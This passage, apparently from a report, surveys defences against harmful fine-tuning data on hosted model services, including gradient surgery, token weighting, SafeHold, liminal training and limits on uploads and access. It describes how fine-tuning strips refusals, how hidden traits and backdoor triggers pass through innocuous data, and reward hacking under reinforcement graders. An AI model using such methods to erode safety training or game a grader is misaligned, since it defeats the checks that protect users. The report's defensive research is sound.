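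$$g_c'=g_c-\frac{g_c\cdot g_s}{\lVert g_s\rVert^2}\,g_s$$

Otherwise they leave $g_c$ alone. In both cases they then add $g_s$, so the model also takes a step towards safety.

Suppose $g_c=(3,1)$ and $g_s=(-1,1)$. Their dot product is −2 and the squared length of $g_s$ is 2, so the formula gives $(3,1)+(-1,1)=(2,2)$. This vector is perpendicular to $g_s$, so a step along it leaves the safety loss unchanged to first order.

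The safety loss is again $D(p_0\,\|\,p_\theta)$, calculated on the safety examples. It compares the probabilities of all next tokens, and these carry far more information than a single written refusal. With only ten safety examples, the harmful-response rate was 4.6%, versus 31.5% when the safety loss just rewarded the refusals.

In the main test, Yi and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B to classify the sentiment of film reviews, with harmful examples making up 5% to 25% of the file. Ordinary training gave an average harmful-response rate of 49.36%, and gradient surgery lowered it to 4.02%. Accuracy on the reviews fell from 94.29% to 93.71%. With gradient surgery, the harmful-response rate stayed between 3.3% and 4.4% across the different shares of harmful examples.

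The conflict that triggers the surgery is slight. The cosine similarity between the two gradients was −0.05 when a quarter of the rows were harmful and −0.16 when all of them were. For a harmless file it was 0.02, so on average there was no conflict to remove. Ordinary data can still weaken refusals, and the method has to rely mainly on the added safety gradient to prevent this. The published results don't show how well this works, because every file in the comparison contained at least 5% harmful rows.

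### Weighting single tokens

A defence can also reduce the influence of suspicious data. *Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) does this for whole examples. It first prepares the original model so that harmful examples produce only small gradients, then gives examples that look harmful less weight during fine-tuning.

Weighting whole rows is too crude when harmful content sits inside an otherwise harmless example. Classifiers also often miss such content, as An, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples*. Their method, DR-SFT, assesses each token using two reference models, the original model and a copy that the provider has deliberately made unsafe by training it on 2,500 harmful answers. If the unsafe copy assigns a token a much higher probability than the original does, the token is probably part of a harmful answer.

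Write $p$ for the probability the original model gives a token, $n$ for the unsafe copy's and $\pi$ for that of the model in training. The loss for the token is

$$-\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi}{p}-\eta\log\frac{\pi}{n}\right)\right),\qquad \eta=1-4\min\left(\frac{p}{p+n},\,\frac12\right)$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. An and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.001. At such a small value, the gradient is almost exactly the ordinary one multiplied by a weight:

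$$w\approx\min\left(1,\ \frac{2p}{p+n}\right)$$

If the original model and the unsafe copy give a token the same probability, it gets full weight. If the original gives it 1% and the unsafe copy gives it 60%, the weight is 0.03, so the model learns almost nothing from it.

The researchers tested DR-SFT on mathematics problems and dialogue summaries that contained harmful content. The table gives harmful-response rates after training.

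| Model | Mathematics, ordinary training | Mathematics, DR-SFT | Summaries, ordinary training | Summaries, DR-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 42.2% | 1.3% | 77.2% | 48.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 81.2% | 33.3% | 83.3% | 40.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 91.5% | 42.0% | 90.0% | 75.4% |

Scores on the customer's task fell by at most 2.6 points in these six cases. DR-SFT always beat the two other defences in the comparison, but a model that answers 75.4% of harmful requests is not safe to host. The results were much better when the training examples were openly harmful and stood alone. On one such set, the share of harmful requests that the three models answered fell from 87.8–95.1% to 1.8–3.9%.

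DR-SFT also helped when models were trained on entirely harmless summaries, which had accidentally weakened refusals. Llama 2's rate fell from 22.1% to 2.1%, but Qwen's fell only from 20.5% to 14.2%. DR-SFT only partly protected against triggers. In one test, Llama 2's rate after DR-SFT was 0.6% without the trigger and 26.3% with it, compared with 85.5% with the trigger after ordinary training.

An and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on the unsafe copy. If a customer's file teaches a kind of harm the copy never learned, the two reference models may make similar predictions, and the harmful tokens would then keep their weight.

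### Training on an entirely harmful file

SafeHold doesn't try to find harmful examples at all. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, and they tested it on files in which every row was harmful. The provider picks eight harmful requests and one standard two-sentence refusal, and uses them for every customer. Each training step minimises

$$L=L_{\text{customer}}+0.6\,L_{\text{first}}+L_{\text{refusal}}$$

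$L_{\text{customer}}$ is the ordinary loss on the customer's data. $L_{\text{first}}$ measures how far the model's probabilities for the first token of its answer to each of the eight requests have moved from the original model's. $L_{\text{refusal}}$ is the ordinary loss on the complete refusal.

The last term is there because protecting the first token isn't enough: a model can start to refuse and then comply. After harmful fine-tuning, a Qwen coding model had at least a 90% probability of opening with a refusal for 32 of the test requests, yet it went on to give harmful content for 22 of them.

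Tian and colleagues fine-tuned five models on 300 harmful examples for two passes and tested them with requests for malicious code. The average harmful-response rate was 95.08% with ordinary training and 23.05% with SafeHold, where the averages for individual models ranged from about 10% to 39%. With $L_{\text{first}}$ as the only safety term, the rate was 71.91%, and with $L_{\text{refusal}}$ alone it was 43.34%. The models' rate before any fine-tuning was 52.03%, so the eight requests made them refuse more often than they originally did.

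The weights need careful tuning. For DeepSeek-Coder, the rate was 34.75% at the chosen weight for $L_{\text{refusal}}$, but 69.65% at half that weight and 59.19% at twice that weight.

The defended models solved 48.41% of a set of programming problems, compared with 38.17% after ordinary training on the same harmful files. They refused only 2.73% of a set of harmless requests, compared with 58.95% for the undefended models. That comparison is a little strange, because the undefended models answered almost all the harmful requests. Neither test measures whether a defended model can still learn a customer's own task, because the files contained no legitimate task.

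### What safety examples cannot reach

Yi, An, Tian and their colleagues used harmful examples from existing collections. None of them tested harmful answers written by the model being trained, or ordinary-looking answers written by an altered copy of it. The tests on ordinary data by An's and Fang's groups come closest to covering files that are harmful only as a set, but that data was not in the model's own style.

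Openly harmful answers should be the easiest of the three cases, whoever wrote them. Gradient surgery and SafeHold measure safety on the provider's own examples, so they respond when refusals weaken, whatever the file's style. DR-SFT may lose some strength because the original model assigns high probability to its own wording. If it gives a token a 30% probability and the unsafe copy gives it 60%, the token's weight is 0.67. The first few tokens should still get little weight if the original model would usually have refused, and An and colleagues found that the suppression is concentrated in those tokens.

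A safety gradient covers only what the safety examples test, so surgery can miss a hidden trait. In the earlier example, a third weight might affect a liking for owls but no answer to a safety example. The customer's gradient would then be, say, $(3,1,5)$ and the safety gradient $(-1,1,0)$. Surgery would give $(2,2,5)$, leaving the push towards owls unchanged.

The same limit holds for the safety loss itself. If training has changed the weights by a small $\Delta$, the gradient of $D(p_0\,\|\,p_\theta)$ is about

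$$g_s\approx F\Delta$$

where the matrix $F$, called the Fisher information, describes how strongly the model's outputs on the safety examples respond to the weights. A change that leaves those outputs alone gives $F\Delta=0$, so nothing pulls it back. This would apply to a political slant, or to a behaviour whose trigger appears in no safety example. A general readiness to do harm would probably alter the answers to harmful requests, and then the safety loss would respond. These are deductions from the formulas, not experimental results.

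DR-SFT would presumably also miss a preference for owls passed on through number sequences. There is no reason harmful training would make the unsafe reference model more likely to produce the numbers an owl-loving teacher writes, so both reference models should assign them about the same probability, and every token would keep nearly its full weight.

Some defences target a specific trait, but the provider has to know what it is. *Inoculation prompting*, which Egan and colleagues list among existing defences, puts the instruction that produces the trait into the training examples. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* proposes limiting how far the model may move along a known trait direction. Hu and colleagues' method for recovering a teacher's instruction from its number lists might identify the trait, but these studies don't test it together with either defence.

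### Holding the model back at the start

One defence has been tested on answers from an altered copy, and it needs neither safety examples nor knowledge of the trait. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, call it liminal training. It penalises distance from the original model on the customer's own examples:

$$L=L_{\text{customer}}+\lambda\,D(p_0\,\|\,p_\theta)$$

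The penalty weight $\lambda$ is 1 during the first of three passes through the data, then falls steadily to zero.

The researchers ran the owl experiment on five small open models with a range of animals, and had the teachers write either number lists or solutions to mathematics problems. With number lists, ordinary training raised the probability of naming the animal by an average of 3.0 percentage points, and liminal training raised it by 0.2. With the mathematics solutions, the increases were 3.32 and 0.85 points. Students given liminal training still gained 22.2 points on a mathematics test, compared with 23.0 for ordinary training. The probabilities are averaged over the whole of training because the preference often rose and fell.

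Yanagisawa and colleagues did not identify why this works. With $\lambda=1$, the loss is lowest roughly halfway between the teacher and the original model, which would weaken both the trait and task performance. Once $\lambda$ reaches zero, the loss is again lowest at the teacher, so one might expect the trait to return. They found that the early penalty was the important part, and a penalty only in the last pass worked much less well. They also tried to pass on misalignment in this way but could not do so reliably, so the evidence covers harmless preferences and one habit of style.

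### What honest customers lose

Average losses on the customer's task are usually small, but some customers would do much worse. The table gives the largest loss reported for each method in its main comparisons. For DR-SFT, this figure covers only the harmless file. The table omits SafeHold because its files contained no customer task.

| Method | Task and model | Ordinary training | With the defence |
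|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient surgery | News topics, Gemma 3 4B | 86.7% | 85.9% |
| DR-SFT | Dialogue summaries, Gemma 3 4B | 50.7 | 47.5 |
| GR-SAP | Pronoun questions, Mistral 7B | 82.4% | 73.1% |
| Liminal training | Gain in mathematics, Llama 3 8B | 34.8 points | 27.5 points |
| Constant KL penalty | Algebra with redefined symbols, Qwen2.5 7B | 37.7% | 0.0% |

The last row comes from Kaczér and colleagues, who swapped the meanings of the arithmetic signs to create a task that contradicts what the model had already learned. A constant penalty for moving away from the original model prevented it from learning this task. The penalty did no harm on questions in Faroese, a language the model had barely learned, where the score rose from 41.6% to 44.6%. So the penalty is probably most harmful to customers who want to override something the model has already learned, such as a firm with its own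 meanings for common terms.

Liminal training has a similar problem with style. Yanagisawa and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on mathematics solutions in French, then asked it questions in English. It answered in French 74.6% of the time after ordinary training and 5.5% of the time after liminal training, the same rate as before training. They count this as a success because nobody had asked for French. But a customer in Paris might upload the same file to get French answers by default, and the training procedure doesn't distinguish a trait the customer wants from one that someone has hidden in the data.

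The methods also differ in how much computation they need. Gradient surgery took nearly four times as much GPU memory and time as ordinary training. A lighter version took about twice as much, but left a harmful-response rate of 11.7% instead of 4.4%. DR-SFT needs about a minute on four H200 chips to train the unsafe copy of a 7-billion-parameter model, and a similar time to score 8,000 customer examples. Adding 5% or 10% more examples requires little beyond the extra training time.

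## What do limits on uploads and access achieve?

A provider can limit who may fine-tune, how much they may upload, what form the answers take and which models they may train. These limits don't depend on recognising harmful data, so they work the same way on data written in the model's own style, though the burden falls mostly on honest customers.

### Approving customers

Microsoft approves customers individually for its most capable fine-tunable model. According to Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, customers can train GPT-5 by invitation only and have to ask their Microsoft account team. Microsoft (2026) announced this in May, along with stronger compliance and service guarantees. Within each customer's organisation, a "Foundry User" can train a model, but only a "Foundry Owner" can deploy it, according to Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*. This stops one employee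 from releasing a model alone, but a dishonest customer would simply hold both roles.

Approving customers takes much less work than reviewing their fine-tuning jobs. OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024) reported that thousands of organisations had trained hundreds of thousands of models. At two hours each, approving 5,000 organisations would take 10,000 hours, while reviewing 300,000 models would take 600,000 hours.

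Approval works by lowering the share of harmful jobs. Suppose 10 jobs in 10,000 are harmful, and approval keeps out nine of them along with a fifth of the honest ones. The auditing agent that Egler and colleagues built, using all its tools at a 1% false positive rate, would then miss about 0.4 harmful jobs, compared with 4.4 without approval. But only one alarm in 143 would point to a harmful job, compared with one in 19 without approval, and reviewers who almost never find anything might stop looking carefully.

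An approved customer can still upload bad data by accident. An honest company might buy a dataset that somebody else wrote, or reuse answers from an older model that has a trait nobody noticed. Requiring approval also tends to exclude academics and small firms, who are less likely to have an account team to ask.

### Smaller files and fewer jobs

Microsoft requires each file to be smaller than 512 MB, or roughly half a million one-kilobyte rows. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* sets a maximum of 50,000 training examples for that method. Caps this large don't prevent any of the effects described so far. Betley and colleagues needed 6,000 rows of insecure code to make GPT-4o misaligned, and one of the mixtures of number lists that made a model answer Michael in German had exactly 50,000 rows.

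A much lower cap on the number of examples would still not stop openly harmful files, since ten examples were enough to remove most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. That result is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's advice to customers that ten examples, its minimum, are too few to influence a model noticeably. Microsoft recommends hundreds or thousands of examples for good results, so a cap in the dozens would make the service useless to most customers.

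Dataset-level checks are also less likely to detect a problem in a small file. In the example of the slanted restaurant reviews, a provider that knew what to count would detect the slant in about 16% of 50-row files, 69% of 200-row files and nearly all 1,000-row files. For this kind of harm, raising the minimum file size might help more than lowering the maximum.

Limiting the number of jobs makes trial and error harder. If a check catches a harmful file 95% of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts passes is

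$$1-0.95^k$$

This is 64% for 20 attempts and 14% for three. The limit has to apply to each verified customer, because otherwise anyone can open another account. Honest customers also need several attempts. Microsoft, for example, recommends experimenting with learning-rate multipliers between 0.02 and 0.2, and trying five values takes five jobs.

A cap on each file doesn't limit the total amount of training if customers can keep training a model they have already fine-tuned, as Microsoft allows with OpenAI models. The safety test then needs to compare each new version with the original model. If five jobs each raise the harmful-response rate by one percentage point, comparing the final version only with the one before it would miss four points of the increase.

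### Narrower formats and uses

A provider could accept only files whose answers come from a short list of labels, such as "refund", "complaint" or "other". An answer chosen from eight labels carries at most three bits, while a list of ten whole numbers between 1 and 999 can carry about 100. Labels therefore leave little room for a hidden pattern, and the provider can easily check for a slant by counting how often each one appears. In the *DataShield* experiments, rows from classification tasks were also among the least likely to weaken refusals.

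Labels are safer because there are few of them and the provider can know what each one means. A narrow format alone isn't enough, since the number lists that passed on a liking for owls also had a very restricted format.

The provider could also enforce the format after training. A hosted model that can return only one of eight labels can't explain how to commit fraud, whatever it has learned. OpenAI and Microsoft let customers define a fixed output structure but don't require it. Requiring it would suit a company that sorts invoices, but it would exclude any company that wants a chatbot to write in the company's house style.

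Fixing the system prompt would be a milder restriction. Microsoft advises customers to deploy a model with the same system message they used in training, because it may otherwise not perform as expected. If the service enforced this, a safety test with that prompt would match the conditions of use. This can matter a great deal, since the preference for wolves that Nief and colleagues studied mostly disappeared without the training prompt. But many customers change their instructions every week, and they would need a new test each time.

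### Which models customers can train

Providers mostly offer older or smaller models for fine-tuning. OpenAI's *Model optimization* lists the GPT-4.1 family for supervised fine-tuning, GPT-4o for images and o4-mini for reinforcement fine-tuning, all from 2024 or 2025. Whatever the reason, this limits the damage, because a model that no longer refuses harmful requests can help with them only as far as its abilities allow. It also means customers start with a weaker model.

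A provider might also make subliminal learning less likely by offering for fine-tuning only a model that customers can't otherwise query, so that they would have no answers from it to upload. In the small Pythia models that Tang and colleagues tested, preferences transferred far less often when teacher and student had different starting weights and data order. The effect of this proposal on large models is unknown. The provider would have to train the separate model from scratch, which is extremely expensive for a large model. The separation would also weaken after a customer's first job, because the resulting model is a close relative of the hidden one.

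### Reinforcement fine-tuning

In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer uploads prompts and a grader, a procedure that scores each answer numerically. The customer uploads no answers for the model to imitate. The service has the model write several answers to each prompt, scores them with the grader, and changes the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

For a prompt $x$, if $r(a)$ is the score of answer $a$, the average change in the weights is proportional to

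$$\sum_a p_\theta(a\mid x)\,r(a)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(a\mid x)$$

Without $r(a)$, this sum is zero when a model trains on a plain sample of its own answers. With $r(a)$, it is also zero if every answer gets the same score. The model therefore learns from differences between scores, and an altered copy of the model has no opportunity to write the training answers.

Suppose a model recommends fish or meat with equal probability. If the grader gives 1 for fish and 0 for meat, the push towards fish is $0.5\times0.5\times(1-0)=0.25$. If it gives both 0.7, there is no push. If the model recommends fish only 1% of the time, grades of 1 and 0 produce a push of about 0.01, so rare behaviour is slow to learn. OpenAI tells customers that the method can't help with a task the model never succeeds at. A model that never complies with harmful requests therefore has some protection, but safety training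 seldom produces such a model.

OpenAI's example is a model that answers questions about a company's security policy. Half of the score depends on whether the model's verdict ("yes", "no" or "needs review") exactly matches the correct one. For the other half, GPT-4o rates the explanation from 0 to 1 by comparing it with the policy and a reference answer. A correct verdict with an explanation rated 0.75 scores 0.875 overall.

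OpenAI screens the prompts before training and tests the finished model in the same 13 categories it uses for supervised fine-tuning. Screening the prompts doesn't show what the grader rewards, since a grader could favour a political slant in answers to perfectly ordinary questions. The difficulty of checking a grader depends on its type:

| Grader | How it scores an answer | What a provider would have to check |
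|---|---|---|
| Text comparison | Similarity to a reference text | The reference texts in the customer's file |
| Model | A language model follows written instructions | The instructions |
| Code | A Python program | Up to 256 KB of code |
| Endpoint (private preview at Microsoft) | The customer's own server returns a score | Only the scores, unless the customer shares the program |

A grader that compares text can bring own-style data back into training. If the file contains reference answers, a grader that measures similarity to them rewards the model for imitating them. A provider would have to check these answers as it would in a supervised file, even though they affect the model only through the grader's score.

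Microsoft runs grader code without network access and for no more than two minutes. Those limits protect Microsoft's systems but don't restrict what the code rewards. At 50 characters a line, 256 KB of code is about 5,000 lines, too many for a quick review. Instead of reading the code, a provider could run the grader on its own test answers, such as a refusal and a harmful answer to the same request, and compare the scores. This is a proposal, and it would work less well on a grader whose scores depend on details in the customer's file.

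Watching the training run is probably the best opportunity. The service generates every answer itself, so the provider can compare high-scoring and low-scoring answers from the same model to the same prompt. The comparison shows what the grader rewards, and the provider doesn't need to know what is normal for this customer. It doesn't take much reading either. In a sample log that OpenAI publishes, one training step used about 500 answers averaging 3,376 tokens, of which all but 46 were reasoning. Twenty such steps would produce about 10,000 answers, with roughly 460,000 tokens after the reasoning.

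Reinforcement fine-tuning can also go wrong when the customer means well. OpenAI and Microsoft both warn of reward hacking, in which a model learns to score highly without doing the task properly. A carelessly designed grader could therefore train a model to cheat even if every prompt is harmless.

The method can't replace supervised fine-tuning for most customers. OpenAI recommends it for tasks on which qualified experts would agree about the answer, which excludes most work on tone and house style. The method can also be expensive. Microsoft pauses a job once training and grading have cost $5,000, while the supervised jobs in Egler and colleagues' study cost $120 on average. Customers can resume a paused job with no further cost limit, so the pause protects them from surprise bills but doesn't restrict what they can train.

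### Accepting only logged answers

A provider could require that every training answer come from its own records. Microsoft already has most of the tools to do this. Its Stored Completions feature builds training files from saved answers that customers can filter but not edit, and Microsoft also offers to write training examples from a customer's documents. Both features are optional, and a rule excluding all other data remains a proposal.

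With logs, a provider can prove which model wrote an answer and under what instructions. It could detect answers from a fine-tuned copy, or from a model that the customer had told to love owls before asking it for numbers. But it can't use the logs to prove that the customer chose fairly among the answers. Before fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with 1.8% of harmful requests. A customer who keeps sending harmful requests to such a model will eventually have enough genuine harmful answers to fill a fine-tuning file.

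Limiting how much customers may discard would restrict this. If they must keep at least a share $s$ of the logged answers, then for any kind of answer,

$$\text{share in the file}\le\frac{\text{share in the log}}{s}$$

With $s=0.5$, harmful answers that make up 1.8% of the log can make up at most 3.6% of the file. But the customer still chooses the prompts and can fill the log with requests that tend to produce the answers they want. The rule would also block ordinary quality control. For example, Wu and colleagues kept only the solutions that agreed with a reference, which could mean discarding most of them.

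A strict version of the rule would leave the model almost nothing to learn. If customers had to keep every answer and the instructions that produced it, the file would be a sample of the model's own output, and the training updates would cancel out on average. Useful training relies on selecting the better answers or leaving out the instructions, and harmful data in the model's own style rely on the same two steps. The rule would also exclude everything that customers' own experts have written, and training on that material may be a hospital or law firm's main reason to fine-tune.

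### Rewriting the answers before training

Another proposal is to have the original model restate every uploaded answer in its own words and train on the restatements. If an altered copy of the model wrote the uploaded answers, this would remove the copy's exact wording and might also remove the trait.

There is a mathematical reason to expect some benefit. Let $P$ be the altered copy's answers and $Q$ the original model's, and let $P'$ and $Q'$ be the same answers after rewriting. Putting both through the same procedure can't make them easier to tell apart:

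$$D(P'\,\|\,Q')\le D(P\,\|\,Q)$$

Rewriting can weaken the statistical trace of the altered copy but never strengthen it, and the amount depends on how freely the model rewrites. A faithful rewrite of a number list is the same list, so the trace remains. If the model instead ignored the uploaded answer and wrote a new one, it would remove the trait along with everything the customer wanted to teach.

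Experiments on paraphrasing have given mixed results. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, 2025) found that small changes such as paraphrasing the prompts were usually enough to suppress the effect. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports a case in which the trait survived after a different model paraphrased every example. Prose can carry a preference in its meaning as well as its wording. A good paraphrase preserves meaning, so the slanted restaurant reviews would still recommend fish 60% of the time.

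How much an honest customer loses from rewriting depends on the purpose of the training. Rewriting should mostly preserve facts and category labels, but it would replace a house style with the model's own, which the customer was trying to get away from. Training on the rewritten data would probably do less damage to the model's other skills, since rewriting lowers the perplexity of human-written answers. Customers would at least need to see the rewritten file, because any mistake in it would end up in their model.

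### What providers offer in December 2026

OpenAI is withdrawing fine-tuning in stages. On 7 May 2026, it closed fine-tuning to organisations that had never used it, and on 2 July to those that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027, but they will get little use from the last ones because GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their fine-tuned versions shut down on 14 January. OpenAI's only model for reinforcement fine-tuning, o4-mini, was due to shut down on 23 October 2026, according to an earlier version of its schedule.

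OpenAI gave practical reasons for ending self-serve fine-tuning. It told developers in an email that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better, that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster", and that fewer uses required fine-tuning (Sawers, 2026, *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*). A customer on OpenAI's forum guessed that the company wanted to save money, but offered no evidence (*OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*).

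Microsoft has let existing customers keep fine-tuning for longer. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), posted in February, extended training for those two models and reported that hundreds of customers used fine-tuned versions of them. Microsoft has since postponed the dates further. The table combines OpenAI's current timetable with Microsoft's as of June 2026, so it omits anything Microsoft has added since.

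| Service | Models | Who can start a training job in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini | Recent users of fine-tuned models, until 6 January 2027 |
| Microsoft | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families, o4-mini | Existing customers, until at least April 2027 |
| Microsoft | GPT-5, reinforcement fine-tuning only | Customers with an invitation |
| Microsoft | Ministral 3B, Qwen 32B, Llama 3.3 70B, gpt-oss-20b | Customers generally, as a preview |

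A new Microsoft customer without an invitation can therefore train only open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. AliciaFrame said these offer the same low-friction experience as OpenAI's models. Customers who already have a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 can keep using it on Microsoft's service until October 2027, nine months longer than on OpenAI's.

Other companies still offer fine-tuning. Sawers reported in May that business customers could fine-tune Google's Gemini through its Vertex AI platform and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon Bedrock. In October 2025, Thinking Machines Lab launched Tinker, a service that trains open-weight models and lets customers download the results. The company can't monitor how customers use a model after they download it.

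### When customers move to open-weight models

The argument against restricting access is that people can fine-tune elsewhere. Anyone with suitable hardware can train an open-weight model, and nobody scans the training file, tests the resulting model or filters its answers. Someone who wants a harmful model doesn't need own-style data to get past checks there.

Restrictions can still help. Suppose ten people try to train a harmful model on a hosted service, an audit stops 5.6 of them, and half of those stopped switch to an open-weight model. The result is 7.2 harmful models. If the service closes and half of the ten switch, the result is five. Closing the service helps less as more people switch, and not at all if everyone does. It helps more if the hosted model is much more capable than the open one, which is a good reason to require approval for the strongest models first.

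Everyone else loses more from the limits. Ordinary data can weaken a model's refusals by accident, and a hosted service at least tests for this before release. A company that moves its customer-service data to an open-weight model loses that test unless it runs one itself, and it may never learn that its model now answers requests it used to refuse. If OpenAI is right that prompting is now good enough, many customers won't move. Laurie Voss of the AI monitoring company Arize, whom Sawers quotes, argues that customers have already split into two groups. A few companies with their own specialists train models more than ever, and the rest now work on the prompts, tools and tests around the model. The companies with specialists could test their models properly, but no provider would require them to.
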